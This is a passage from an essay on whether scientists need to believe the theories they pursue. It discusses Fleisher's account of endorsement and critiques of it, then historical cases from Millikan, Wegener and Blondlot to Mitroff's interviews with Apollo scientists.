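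Laudan's advice helps a new theory only once it has started to make progress. It covers only what to work on, but scientists also defend their theories in print, answer objections and try to persuade their colleagues, which looks a great deal like belief.

### Endorsing a theory one does not believe

In *Rational Endorsement*, the philosopher Will Fleisher imagines an entomologist, Ellie, who studies the brightly coloured Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic, and she thinks this explanation is more likely than a newer hypothesis, that the moths use the colours and the polarised light from their wings to signal to one another. Nobody has done behavioural studies to test the newer hypothesis, and few people are working on it, so Ellie takes it up. She gathers evidence for it, answers objections and sometimes asserts that it is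 true, though outside work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

Fleisher calls her attitude endorsement. By his definition, a researcher endorses a claim within a field only if she:

1. is disposed to assert the claim or express commitment to it in some other way;
2. considers herself obliged to defend it;
3. uses it as a premise in her further reasoning;
4. shapes her research programme partly around it;
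5. is resiliently committed to it;
6. regards it as a live option, meaning that she does not know it to be false;
7. aims, in endorsing it, to promote healthy inquiry.

The third condition resembles Cohen's acceptance, and the fourth resembles Laudan's pursuit. The duty to defend the claim and the resilience go beyond both. Fleisher uses "resilience" to mean that Ellie can reasonably stay committed despite strong contrary evidence. The sixth condition excludes engineers who build bridges with Newton's mechanics, since they know it is not strictly true. In *A Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher loosens the definition so that the conditions typically hold but need not all hold in every case. He also allows that someone can endorse and believe the same claim.

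Belief and endorsement require different kinds of reasons. Few people are working on the signalling hypothesis, which is no evidence that it is true, so it would be irrational for Ellie to believe it on those grounds. But it is a good reason to endorse the hypothesis, because scientists learn more if someone explores it. A researcher can also have reason to endorse a theory because it is easy to test, because she has the right equipment, or because she finds it exciting. According to Fleisher, being near a good sandwich shop would not be the right kind of reason, even if eating well helped her think more clearly, because it is not an accepted reason in scientific fields for choosing a theory.

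Fleisher cites a study by Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt as evidence that committed advocates are useful. The study examines the dispute over small skeletons from the Indonesian island of Flores. Some researchers assigned them to a new human species, and others thought they belonged to modern humans with a disorder that stunted their growth. Each side looked for new evidence to convince the other, re-examined old assumptions and had to face objections it might otherwise have ignored. These benefits of disagreement do not depend on whether the advocates believed what they were defending.

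Endorsing a theory may not require believing it, but it may still involve emotional attachment. Fleisher writes that someone who endorses a theory "wants to see it turn out to be true". A scientist who wants this strongly enough has an emotional stake in the answer, and could misjudge the evidence for the same reason that an attached believer might.

### A numerical case

Fleisher treats endorsement as a decision under uncertainty. A researcher should endorse the theory with the highest expected value:

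expected value of endorsing T = Σ P(state of the world, if one endorses T) × value of endorsing T in that state

Five rules govern the values. Endorsing a theory is worth at least as much if it is true as if it is false, a more informative theory is worth at least as much as a vaguer one, and a contradiction is never worth more than anything else. The value also rises with how much the researcher's own work improves the theory's chance of success. Finally, under a rule Fleisher calls Inertia, a theory becomes much more valuable to a researcher once she has endorsed it.

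The fourth rule comes from Philip Kitcher's and Michael Strevens's formal models of how a scientific community should divide its effort. In those models, scientists who want credit move to neglected projects because they can contribute more there. Fleisher wants scientists who care only about inquiry to have a reason to do the same.

Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose Ellie thinks the warning theory has an 80 percent chance of being true and the signalling theory 20 percent, and that exactly one of them is right. Twenty people are already working on the warning theory and one on the signalling theory. If a theory is true, each person working on it has an independent one in five chance of finding decisive evidence. Ellie makes a difference only if the theory she works on is true, everyone else working on it fails and she succeeds. The chances of this are:

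warning theory: 0.8 × 0.8²⁰ × 0.2 = 0.18 percent

signalling theory: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 3.2 percent

In each line, the first number is the probability that the theory is true, the second is the chance that all the others fail, and the third is Ellie's chance of success. She can contribute about 17 times as much by working on the theory she considers a quarter as likely.

Now suppose she endorses the signalling theory and the evidence then turns against it. The table gives the value of each option in percentage points, ignoring any benefit from work on a false theory. The last column applies Inertia by tripling the value of the theory she has endorsed.

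| Probability of the signalling theory | Warning theory | Signalling theory | Signalling theory with Inertia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.18 | 3.2 | 9.6 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.80 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 0.1% | 0.23 | 0.016 | 0.048 |

At 5 percent, Ellie should carry on even without Inertia, because so few people are working on the signalling theory. At 1 percent, she should stay only because of Inertia, and at 0.1 percent she should leave. Ordinary considerations about where she is needed can therefore justify a lot of persistence.

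Inertia is harder to defend. Fleisher requires the value to become much higher but does not specify how much. A large enough bonus would keep Ellie working on the signalling theory at any probability above zero, which would make her decisions as unresponsive to evidence as those of someone certain of the theory. A bonus makes sense if it represents something real, such as equipment and skills that would be useless on another project. Otherwise the rule only describes her persistence without justifying it.

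### Evidence that scientists do believe their theories

Ellie is imaginary, and the philosopher Ward Jones doubts that many scientists resemble her. In *Is Scientific Theory Commitment Doxastic or Practical*, he presents evidence that scientists generally believe the theories they are committed to. He starts from a limit on how people can explain their own beliefs. I can say that you believe a theory because it made you famous, but I cannot sincerely say this of myself, because I begin to lose a belief once I am convinced that it has nothing to do with the truth. Acceptance has no such limit, so a lawyer can sincerely say that she treats her client as innocent because it is her job.

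Jones infers that if scientists cannot explain their own commitments by anything except evidence, those commitments are probably beliefs. He cites interviews with biochemists by the sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay during a 1970s dispute over how cells produce usable energy. Biochemists on both sides attributed their own views to the experiments and their opponents' views to strong personalities, dogmatism or having too much invested in a theory. Jones also mentions Jonas Salk, who developed the first successful polio vaccine. In his introduction to a sociological study of the institute he headed, Salk wrote that he found the book "uncomfortable or even painful in places".

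Another possible explanation is that scientists think it bad form to give any reason except evidence. Jones replies that the habit can't be peculiar to scientific manners, because people in every truth-seeking field avoid appealing to personal benefits. But all academic fields could share the same manners. The biochemists may also have been crediting themselves with better motives than their opponents, as most people do in a quarrel.

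Even if Jones is right, his conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because he defines belief broadly. He counts scientists as believing a theory if they think it more probable than its rivals, or if they believe only that it is empirically adequate. A biochemist who gave one theory a 40 percent chance of being true and three others 20 percent each would count as believing the first, despite thinking it probably false. Jones is also describing how scientists generally behave, and he accepts that they may work without belief at some stages of an investigation. Ellie's hypothesis, which nobody has tested, is at such a stage.

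Real cases like Ellie's, in which a scientist asserts a theory she thinks is probably false, are surprisingly hard to find. In *Endorsement and Assertion*, Fleisher offers the example of Greger Larson, an evolutionary biologist who wrote with colleagues that genetic and archaeological evidence reveals that people domesticated dogs twice. When a journalist asked how confident he was, Larson said that if he was being bold it was "a 7 out of 10". Fleisher thinks this is too low for full belief. But someone who gives a claim a 70 percent chance thinks it much more likely true than false, so in the ordinary sense Larson did believe it. He asserted it more firmly than he believed it, which is common and much less puzzling than what Ellie does.

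### Whether it is honest to assert what one does not believe

Critics of endorsement say that it allows researchers to be insincere, because asserting something normally implies that you believe it. Fleisher answers that researchers make assertions for two purposes. A geneticist who reports the result of a DNA test is adding to the shared evidence and expects her colleagues to take her word for it, so she needs good grounds for it. When she then says that people domesticated dogs twice, she is advocating an answer to an open question and expects them to debate it. Her colleagues know this, so she does not deceive them even if she doesn't believe the claim.

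On this view, sincerity means not trying to mislead anyone, which does not require belief. If I tell you to go home while secretly wanting you to stay, I am insincere, even though an order is not something anyone can believe.

Fleisher's weakest assumption is that colleagues understand advocacy in this way. Suppose the geneticist says, "Dogs were domesticated twice, but I don't believe it". Fleisher admits that this sounds absurd and explains that it would undermine her advocacy, as a similar remark about a client's innocence would undermine a defence lawyer's. But if her colleagues already took her to be endorsing the claim without believing it, they would learn nothing from the admission, so it could damage her case only if they had assumed that she believed the claim. Fleisher suggests that this might change if more people recognised endorsement, so the account defends a reformed practice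 better than the present one. Newspaper readers are even less likely to know the convention, and Fleisher wants researchers to separate professional debate more clearly from what they tell the public.

Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright take a more permissive position, arguing that scientists can properly publish a main conclusion even if it is false, the total evidence does not support it and they do not believe it themselves. Their chief example is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued from 1907 that X-rays and gamma rays consist of pairs of oppositely charged particles. In 1908 he wrote that his proof for gamma rays "almost surely" held for X-rays too, but in a private letter he called the theory the best model anyone could devise at present and said he had "no right to claim more". Experiments with crystals in 1912 showed that X-rays behave as waves, but Bragg's papers had stimulated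 a productive debate.

Buckwalter (2023), in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, argues the opposite, that authors should believe a paper's central claims when they publish it. He replies that Bragg hedged at least some of his published claims, and that the letter suggests Bragg respected the norm. The letter is poor evidence for either side about what Bragg believed in 1908, because he wrote it in 1910 and may have become less confident in between. But he kept defending the theory in print after 1910, so Dang and Bright are right that he was a more committed advocate in public than in private.

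Buckwalter mainly argues that belief responds to evidence, so papers whose authors believe them should contain fewer false claims than papers whose authors do not. He also thinks readers have to trust authors about everything a paper leaves out, and could not do so if hoaxes were acceptable. Researchers with doubts can still publish by claiming less. Someone unsure whether the universe is a computer simulation can write that the evidence suggests it, or that the chances are about even.

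This advice would suit Ellie, who could write that the signalling hypothesis accounts for the polarised light and deserves a behavioural test, since she believes both claims. She could work on the hypothesis for her whole career without publishing anything she thought false. Buckwalter's norm therefore restricts what scientists may assert but lets them persist with theories they do not believe.

Fleisher objects to the norm on practical grounds. If researchers may publish only what they believe, those who want to publish bold claims have a motive to talk themselves into believing them. The norm is meant to keep papers honest, but it could make these researchers worse judges of the evidence. Neither philosopher has data on how often this happens.

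### Keeping advocacy apart from belief for years

Buckwalter doubts that people could keep up work as long, risky and hard as research without usually thinking that what they were pursuing was right. This is a reasonable guess about most researchers, though some might need only the faith Duhem recommended, that the work will be fruitful.

A more serious worry is that endorsement turns into belief. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele (2022) studied this at international debating competitions, where the organisers assign each team a side at random. Debaters came to favour the side they had to argue, even in their judgements of relevant facts, where they could earn money for accuracy. This shift occurred before the debate began. Because the assignment was random, the debaters' earlier opinions cannot explain the difference. If preparing one speech can shift beliefs, twenty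 years of defending a hypothesis might shift them more, although scientists keep receiving new data, which could counteract the effect.

There is also some evidence that pretended advocacy works less well than sincere advocacy. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues (2001) compared groups containing a genuine dissenter with groups in which someone played devil's advocate, and found that genuine dissent did more to improve the group's thinking. Fleisher insists that endorsement is not role-playing, because Ellie stays committed and builds her work around the theory. The experiment did not include anyone like her, so it is unclear whether her colleagues would respond to her as they would to a believer or to a devil's advocate.

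Asking scientists would not reliably show whether they have kept belief separate from endorsement. If Jones is right about how people explain their own beliefs, a researcher who had slipped from endorsing a theory into believing it would sincerely attribute the change to the evidence. Private letters such as Bragg's are better evidence, but few survive, and their writers rarely say how probable they think a theory is.

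A better study would follow doctoral students whose supervisors had assigned them, as randomly as possible, to test one of two rival theories. Each year the students would privately estimate the chance that a forthcoming experiment would favour their theory, and they would be paid for accuracy. Scientists from neighbouring fields would make the same estimate from the same published evidence. If students could endorse a theory without coming to believe it, their estimates would stay close to the outsiders' however hard they defended the theory in public. If advocacy produced belief, the estimates of students on opposite sides would diverge even though they had read the same papers. The researchers would also have to record who quit, because students who never came to believe their theory might be the first to leave.

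## Historical cases of research with and without belief

Some scientists worked for years on theories they rejected. If even one of them did excellent work, then excellent work on a theory does not require believing it. Examples of productive believers are much weaker evidence about whether belief matters. If nine in ten physicists believe the theories they work on, believers will make about nine in ten discoveries even if belief makes no difference. Because scientists' beliefs were not assigned at random, a historian who wanted to learn whether belief helps would have to compare the success rates of believers and disbelievers with similar talents, equipment and problems.

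### Three approaches to electricity

The philosopher Curtis Forbes compares three rival groups who studied electricity and magnetism at the same time in the nineteenth century in *Philosophy of Science and its Influence on Scientific Practice*. The work became an article in the journal *Synthese* in 2017.

Wilhelm Weber, in Göttingen, was a realist about electrical particles. He thought that charges and currents consisted of two kinds of particle acting on each other instantly at a distance, and he expected them to explain atoms and gravity too. This belief gave him things to measure. In his law, the force between two particles depends on how they move as well as on the distance r between them:

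F = (e₁e₂/r²) × (1 − v²/C² + 2ra/C²)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the charges, v is the speed at which the particles approach or separate, a is the rate at which v changes, and C is a constant. If v is steady and equal to C, the force vanishes. In 1856 Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch found that C was about 439,450 kilometres per second.

James Clerk Maxwell used the measurement without sharing Weber's belief in the particles. In his theory, electrical disturbances travel through a medium at a speed equal to C divided by √2, or about 310,740 kilometres per second. That was within 2 percent of the speed of light as then measured, and Maxwell concluded that light is an electromagnetic wave. He had reached his equations partly by imagining the medium as a machine with spinning parts, and he dropped the machinery once he had them. Forbes classes him as an instrumentalist, someone who values whatever works.

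The Berlin physicist Hermann von Helmholtz thought that experiments reveal only observable things. He arranged charged and current-carrying objects in new ways and recorded the changes in energy, without committing himself to any account of what electricity is. He hoped to find an effect that neither Weber's theory nor Maxwell's could accommodate. He never found one, but in the late 1880s his student Heinrich Hertz used the same methods to produce electric waves, which Maxwell's theory had predicted. Hertz wrote that the other theories, including Helmholtz's, were "compelled to deny" them.

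Forbes suggests that realism suits fine measurement, instrumentalism suits building broad theories, and empiricism suits the search for new effects. Forbes calls this a working hypothesis that one case study cannot establish, and wants surveys that compare scientists' philosophies with their achievements. The proposal is part of a shift that Boucher and Forbes (2024) describe in *The pragmatic turn in the scientific realism debate*, from asking whether realism is true to asking how to decide whether to be a realist.

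The comparison has only one group for each philosophy, so it cannot separate the effect of philosophy from the effects of training, equipment and temperament. Maxwell also fits his label poorly. He was a realist on some points, writing in 1865 that when he spoke of the energy of the electromagnetic field he wished "to be understood literally". In 1868 he also did the kind of work that Forbes associates with realists, making his own precise measurement of the constant that Weber had measured. The case better supports the more modest conclusion that physicists who disagreed about what electricity is could still use one another's results.

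### Millikan and the light quantum

While working on his waves, Hertz noticed that ultraviolet light made it easier for sparks to jump between pieces of metal. Physicists later worked out that the light was knocking electrons out of the metal, which they called the photoelectric effect. In 1902 Philipp Lenard found that brighter light did not give the electrons more energy, as one would expect if light were a wave. Einstein proposed in 1905 that light consists of separate packets of energy, or light quanta, now called photons. If one packet frees one electron, the energy of the fastest electrons should be:

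E = hν − P

Here ν is the frequency of the light, h is Planck's constant, and P is the energy needed to get an electron out of the metal. An experimenter can find E from the voltage that just stops the electrons. If Einstein's equation is right, a graph of this voltage against frequency is a straight line whose slope is h divided by the charge of the electron.

The American physicist Robert Millikan tested Einstein's photoelectric equation in Chicago. He sealed blocks of sodium, potassium and lithium in a vacuum and scraped them clean with a rotating knife, which he controlled from outside with magnets. Holton (2000) reports in *Millikan's struggle with theory* that the light ranged in wavelength from 546 nanometres (green) to 240 (ultraviolet). When Millikan plotted the voltage needed to stop the freed electrons against the light's frequency, the points fell on a straight line. The slope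 for sodium implies that electrons freed by the ultraviolet light take about 2.9 volts more to stop than those freed by the green. In 1916 he published a value of Planck's constant, h, that he thought was accurate to about 0.5 percent.

Millikan did not believe in light quanta. In the same paper he called them a "bold, not to say reckless" hypothesis, and Bolles (2004), in *Einstein Defiant*, quotes him as saying that Einstein's theory seemed "wholly untenable". Millikan preferred to think that the metal contained oscillators of every frequency, which gradually stored energy from the light waves until they ejected an electron. A year later he compared Einstein's equation to a building still standing after somebody had knocked out its foundations.

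Millikan's doubts about light quanta were reasonable at the time. Stuewer (2006), in *Einstein's Revolutionary Light–Quantum Hypothesis*, shows that almost all physicists had rejected light quanta by about 1913, and had good reasons. Light beams can cancel each other out, as waves do. Three prominent physicists had derived Einstein's equation without his quanta. The crystal experiments of 1912 had also convinced physicists that X-rays were waves. *Millikan's measurement of Planck's constant* (2013) reports that when Millikan confirmed the equation, other physicists agreed with him that he had not confirmed the photon.

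The American Physical Society repeats a popular story that Millikan was sure Einstein's photoelectric equation was wrong and spent a decade trying to disprove it. His Nobel lecture, *The electron and the light-quant from the experimental point of view* (1924), partly supports this, since he said there that the result was "contrary to my own expectation". But Holton finds little trace of that expectation in Millikan's earlier papers, and the intensive work took three years, from 1912 to 1915. Millikan's disbelief in light quanta is much better documented. In the same lecture he said that the equation was now beyond dispute but that light quanta were still "far from being established".

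Millikan also provides an unusual comparison, because he measured something he did believe in. From 1909 he timed tiny charged oil drops as they rose and fell between metal plates, and found that their charges were always whole-number multiples of a smallest charge, that of the electron. He told his Nobel audience that the electron was "neither an uncertainty nor an hypothesis". Here are his results alongside modern values:

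| | Millikan's value | Modern value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge of the electron, in electrostatic units | 4.774 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.803 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.6% |
| Planck's constant, in erg-seconds | 6.57 × 10⁻²⁷ | 6.626 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.8% |

Millikan calculated Planck's constant by multiplying the slope of his photoelectric line by his value for the electron's charge. With the modern charge, the same slope gives 6.61 × 10⁻²⁷ erg-seconds, only about 0.2 percent too low. Most of the error in his result therefore came from his oil-drop measurement of the charge, whose theory he believed, rather than from the photoelectric experiment, whose theory he rejected. The comparison shows that he measured just as well without belief, but not that belief made him careless, because the error in the charge came from a slightly wrong figure for the viscosity of air.

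Millikan's work is evidence against the claim that rigorous, sustained work on a theory requires belief in it. He described his main motive as devising decisive tests of other people's ideas, which he could pursue without a stake in the answer. But he was only testing light quanta, while Einstein developed the idea for almost twenty years with very little support. Polanyi could reply that a neglected theory needs at least one passionate advocate, even if the people who test it are indifferent or hostile.

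### Wegener and the moving continents

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, argued at a meeting in Frankfurt in January 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. He was 31 and had been reading geology seriously for about four months. The coasts on either side of the Atlantic seemed to fit together, and they had similar rocks and fossils. Geologists often explained the fossils by supposing that animals had crossed land bridges that later sank. Wegener objected that continents consist of lighter rock than the material they float on, so a land bridge could not sink to the ocean floor. Joining the continents also brought together the traces of ancient ice sheets in South America, southern Africa, India and Australia. If the continents had always been where they are now, the ice would have covered much of the southern hemisphere.

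Wegener was committed to continental drift but openly treated it as fallible. In a letter of December 1911 he asked why anyone should hesitate to throw the old view overboard, yet he regarded drift as a working hypothesis until surveyors could measure it. He revised his book on drift through four editions between 1915 and 1929, and in the third he dropped a mistaken claim that continental rock melts at a higher temperature than the rock below it. To explain what moved the continents, he suggested forces from the earth's rotation and the tides, which are far too weak. In 1912 he had also suggested that the floor of the Atlantic was tearing open along its central ridge and that hot material was rising to fill the gap. This was close to the modern explanation, but he later abandoned it.

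Wegener's critics thought that conviction had ruined his judgement. Discover Magazine's *Continental Drift* quotes the British geologist Philip Lake, who said that Wegener was "not seeking truth" but "advocating a cause". Smithsonian Magazine's *When Continental Drift Was Considered Pseudoscience* quotes an American palaeontologist who accused him of working himself into "a state of auto-intoxication". The critics had some grounds, because Wegener accepted Danish measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving west, although its real movement was far too slow for the instruments of the time to detect.

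Wegener's own test of the theory also failed, because the measurements were too imprecise to detect the real drift. He thought that Greenland had separated from Europe so recently that the two must be moving apart by about two metres a year. The real figure is about two centimetres. Surveyors found longitude by timing the stars. A point on the equator moves 465 metres per second as the earth turns, so a timing error of a hundredth of a second shifts its measured position by nearly five metres. An international project measured longitudes between 1925 and 1933. In those eight years, continents would have moved 16 metres apart at Wegener's rate, but only 16 centimetres at the real rate. The project found no significant movement, which counted against his dates for the separation but not against drift itself.

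Historians often say that geologists rejected continental drift because Wegener had no convincing mechanism. Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, disputes this, noting that geologists in the 1920s were complaining about the lack of decent theories of how mountains form. Wegener had some distinguished supporters. He died on the Greenland ice sheet in November 1930. In the 1950s other scientists tested his idea by measuring the magnetism of ancient rocks, which records how far from the poles they formed, and confirmed that the continents had moved. In the 1960s geologists replaced his model of drifting continents with one of moving plates that carry the ocean floor as well as the continents.

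Persisting with continental drift probably harmed Wegener less than it would have harmed a geologist. He earned his living in meteorology, drift took up perhaps half his time, and by the late 1920s he was more interested in his next expedition than in arguing about continents. His case shows that a convinced advocate can keep a good idea available for others to test, but nobody knows whether he would have done the same if he had thought drift merely promising.

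### Blondlot and the rays that did not exist

Expectation can affect how even a careful scientist reads an instrument. In December 1921 the American physicist Arthur Compton was studying X-rays that had bounced off electrons. He misidentified a peak in his data and concluded that the wavelength had grown by about a third. This made the ratio of the old wavelength to the new 0.75, close to the 0.74 given by a mistaken wave theory he favoured. By October 1922 he had found the right peak, which gave a ratio of 0.969, and an altered version of the wave theory gave 0.966. A month later he explained the same data by treating X-rays as quanta that collide with electrons like billiard balls. Stuewer uses the story as an example of good data lasting longer than bad theories. Compton's explanation won acceptance for light quanta after further experiments in 1925.

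René Blondlot, a physicist in Nancy, never corrected a similar mistake. He was a skilled experimenter who in 1891 had measured the speed of Hertz's electric waves to within about 1 percent of the modern figure. In 1903 he announced a new radiation, named N-rays after his city and university. Almost everything seemed to emit them, apart from green wood and metal soaked in ether or chloroform. To detect the rays, observers sat in a dark room and judged whether a faint spark or a patch of glowing paint had brightened slightly.

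Many people saw the effect. The psychologist Terence Hines reports in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?* that researchers published at least 30 papers confirming the rays within a year of the announcement, and some of the support came from outside France, according to The Spectator (1907). But many skilled physicists, especially in Britain and Germany, could not see the effect. The American physicist Robert W. Wood went to Nancy to find out why, and described his visit in a September 1904 letter to *Nature*, which Hines reprints.

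Wood's hosts told him that a hand placed in the path of the rays would dim the spark. He asked them to say when his hand was there, and they never got it right. They said an aluminium prism spread the rays into a spectrum. He secretly removed the prism in the dark, and they kept finding the spectrum in the same place. They said a steel file held near the eyes made a dim clock face easier to read. He replaced the file with a piece of wood, and the clock still looked clearer to them.

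Wood's hosts failed three times out of three to say which way round the prism was, but guessing would produce that result one time in eight. The tests with the missing prism and the piece of wood are stronger evidence against N-rays, because the effect persisted without its supposed cause. Blondlot also had photographs in which N-rays appeared to brighten the spark. Wood noticed that the experimenter built up each picture from five-second exposures and moved the plate by hand, knowing which picture was supposed to be brighter. Lingering on that picture for an extra half second each time would have increased its exposure by 10 percent.

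Wood proposed a better experiment. N-rays supposedly could not pass through water, so one assistant would place either a wet or a dry screen in front of the spark, both sealed to look identical. Another assistant would take the photographs without knowing which screen was in place. If N-rays existed, the brightness of each of a dozen photographs should show which screen was used. Someone guessing would get all twelve right about once in 4,096 attempts.

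After Wood's letter, the French Academy of Sciences received only one more report confirming N-rays. Blondlot retired in 1909 and kept looking for them. His belief kept him working on a phenomenon that was not real, but his method was as much to blame. Millikan read voltages from an instrument, whereas Blondlot relied on the eyesight of people who knew what they were supposed to see. With Wood's sealed screens, even a firm believer in N-rays could have discovered that they did not exist.

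### Comparing the cases

| | Belief | Persistence | Output | Correction by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodynamics | Weber believed in his particles, Maxwell discarded his models and Helmholtz avoided commitment | Years of work in each group | Measured constants, field equations and electric waves | Hertz's waves discredited Weber's and Helmholtz's theories |
| Millikan | Accepted the equation but rejected light quanta | Three years of intensive work, with doubts about quanta until at least 1924 | An accurate value of Planck's constant | Compton and others established light quanta by 1925 |
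| Wegener | Convinced of drift, though he called it a hypothesis | From 1912 until about 1929 | A correct central idea, with wrong forces and dates | Rock magnetism confirmed drift, and plate tectonics replaced his mechanism |
| Blondlot | Convinced | From 1903 until after 1909 | Many papers about a nonexistent effect | Failed replications and Wood's tests |

Wegener and Blondlot have similar entries in the columns for belief and persistence, and Wegener's opponents even accused him of the self-deception that actually afflicted Blondlot. A colleague could not have told from their conviction which of them was right. Other people's measurements eventually settled the question. This took about a year and a half for Blondlot, because any good physics laboratory could look for N-rays, and more than forty years for Wegener, because geologists had no reliable way to detect the movement of continents.

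A mistaken believer can do less harm when the error is corrected quickly. Many researchers wasted time on N-rays, but only for a few years. If testing for them had required an instrument that nobody could build until 1950, Blondlot might have died a respected physicist with a school of followers.

### The missing failures

People who admire scientific stubbornness usually cite Wegener, and rarely cite anyone who was equally stubborn and wrong. Suppose 1,000 scientists spend their careers defending theories that their colleagues reject, and 20 of them turn out to be right. If historians write about half of the 20 and only one in a hundred of the other 980, readers will learn of about ten who were right and ten who were wrong. Stubborn dissent will seem to succeed half the time, when its true success rate is 2 percent. Nobody has counted the real numbers. Most scientists who were stubborn and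 wrong are forgotten, but Blondlot is remembered because his exposure made a good story.

Even people who are right may be left out of the historical record. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, lists people who suggested before Wegener that the continents had once been joined. The mapmaker Abraham Ortelius suggested it in 1596. In 1858, Antonio Snider-Pellegrini drew maps of the continents before and after their separation, and in 1910 the American geologist Frank Taylor published a detailed version of the idea. When geologists accepted moving continents in the 1960s, they chose Wegener as the idea's founder. The choice was reasonable, since he had assembled far more evidence than most of the others, but geologists made it only after they knew the idea was right.

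A fair count of how often persistent dissenters were right would start with a list of theories chosen without regard to outcome, such as every unpopular theory that appeared in certain journals in a certain decade. It would also have to include scientists who gave up. If 2 percent of persistent dissenters were right, we would learn little about the value of persistence unless we also knew how many of those who changed their minds had abandoned a correct theory. That group includes Stas, who gave up Prout's hypothesis because of his own excellent measurements, and must include many scientists now forgotten.

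Scientists' memories introduce another bias. In his 1950 autobiography, published when he was 82, Millikan included a chapter on his experimental proof that photons exist. He wrote that his results had "proved simply and irrefutably" to him that light gives its energy directly to the electron, leaving hardly any room for an interpretation other than Einstein's. In his papers from 1916 and 1917, he had written the opposite. A historian who had only the autobiography would count Millikan among the scientists whose belief in a theory led them to confirm it.

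## What scientists say in interviews and surveys

Researchers who question scientists while a dispute is still open can avoid the hindsight that distorted Millikan's autobiography, although the scientists may still misjudge their own motives.

### The moon scientists

In *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*, Ian Mitroff describes interviewing more than 40 scientists who took part in the Apollo moon missions. He interviewed each of them four times over about three years, between missions, so new evidence arrived before each new round. He wanted to find scientists who had committed to a theory about the moon before the first landing and see whether they would give it up.

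Almost all the scientists interviewed laughed at the idea that scientists are dispassionate observers. They could not discuss the evidence for a theory without reacting, often heatedly, to the people who had proposed it. They said scientists looked for evidence for their own theories and tried to refute only their opponents'.

Many also thought science ought to work this way. One said that without bias, some sides of an argument would never be heard, which is close to Popper's reason for tolerating dogmatists. Others said commitment gives scientists energy. One said that without it they would lack the drive "to press forward sometimes against extremely difficult odds", and mentioned the physical and bureaucratic obstacles to collecting data on the moon.

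It is unclear whether these remarks about energy describe attachment to a theory. A geologist who fights officials for two years to get an instrument onto a spacecraft may care about the experiment, or about where the moon came from, and either reason would hold whichever theory the results favoured. Another scientist came closer to describing attachment when he said that competition and "warding off attacks against what you've published" spur people on, though this could be concern for a reputation more than for a theory.

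Two of the scientists described something like Fleisher's endorsement. One said that nobody listens to neutral statements, so scientists take stronger positions in public than they hold in private. They want colleagues to associate them with a point of view "even if for you it's just a possibility". The other said that scientists have to overcommit to be heard, but not so outrageously that colleagues dismiss them as crackpots. The behavior they described resembles that of Ellie, the imaginary entomologist, but its purpose was to attract attention, whereas Fleisher requires endorsers to aim at healthy inquiry.

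The scientist who spoke of difficult odds thought that theorists need commitment to a theory but experimenters can do good work without it, which fits the contrast between Einstein and Millikan. He said that a good scientist will change a theory if most of the evidence goes against it, but admitted that scientists subconsciously give less priority to unfavourable data. He therefore thought that commitment gives scientists energy but can also lead them into error.

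Mitroff grants that many of the reasons his interviewees gave may be "nothing more than outright rationalizations", but he thinks they are still worth studying because they reveal the rules by which scientists operate. The reasons are good evidence of what these scientists approved of, but much weaker evidence of what motivated their work, because people who have defended a theory for ten years have an obvious interest in saying that science needs people like them.

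### The three most attached scientists

Mitroff asked scientists which of their colleagues were most committed to their theories and least likely to change their minds because of the Apollo data. They repeatedly named the same three, whom they also most often judged outstanding. Over the three years, they saw virtually no change in the three scientists' positions.

Early in the study, several interviewees had independently suggested classifying scientists by how far they are willing to go beyond the data. At one extreme were bold theorists, of whom the three were the leading examples. At the other were careful experimenters, who dismissed speculation as "finger-painting in the sky". Mitroff asked everyone to rate the three theorists, a scientist with an intermediate style, an experimenter whom they regarded as typical of the programme, and themselves. They used ten seven-point scales, and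 four of the average ratings bear on attachment and ability:

| Scale | Three most attached | Intermediate scientist | Typical experimenter | Raters themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased or impartial | Two markedly biased, one moderately biased | In the middle | In the middle | Moderately impartial |
| Brilliant or dull | One extremely brilliant, two markedly brilliant | Markedly brilliant | In the middle | In the middle |
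| Creative or unimaginative | One extremely creative, two markedly creative | Markedly creative | In the middle | Moderately creative |
| Rigid or flexible | Two moderately rigid, one in the middle | Moderately flexible | Moderately rigid | Markedly flexible |

Mitroff concluded that great scientists are more likely than ordinary ones to become rigidly committed to their ideas. His own ratings only partly support this. Colleagues considered the intermediate scientist about as brilliant and creative as two of the three theorists, but also flexible and no more biased than impartial. They considered the typical experimenter moderately rigid but did not consider him brilliant.

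On average, the raters claimed to be more impartial and more flexible than any of the five colleagues they rated. People who derided the idea of an impartial scientist apparently made an exception for themselves, much as the biochemists in Jones's example did.

The differences between the ratings were too large to be due to chance. But they show only that about 40 people saw five individuals differently, and two of the three types had only one representative each. Interviewees also disagreed about the three theorists. One called them "the lunatic fringe" and another the creative vanguard of the profession.

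Reputation is a doubtful measure of achievement, and Mitroff did not measure output, such as discoveries or correct predictions about the rocks. If nobody listens to neutral statements, a scientist who loudly defends a bold theory could gain a reputation for both greatness and stubbornness. Success could also cause attachment, since someone with a famous theory has more to lose. The study also had no comparison group. Everyone Mitroff interviewed was successful enough to work on Apollo, so he could not have met anyone whose career had ended early because of attachment to a bad theory.

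The claim that the three theorists refused to change their views also rests on the perceptions of colleagues, the same ones who had predicted the refusal. Refusing was not necessarily a mistake, because the early Apollo rocks did not settle where the moon came from. Most planetary scientists now think the moon formed from the debris of a collision between the earth and another body, but that theory attracted little attention until the mid-1970s.

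Mitroff also asked the scientists repeatedly how probable they considered various hypotheses. *On Evaluating the Scientific Contribution of the Apollo Moon Missions* uses information theory to measure how much the missions changed the scientists' beliefs. The usual measure of uncertainty in information theory is:

uncertainty in bits = −Σ p log₂ p

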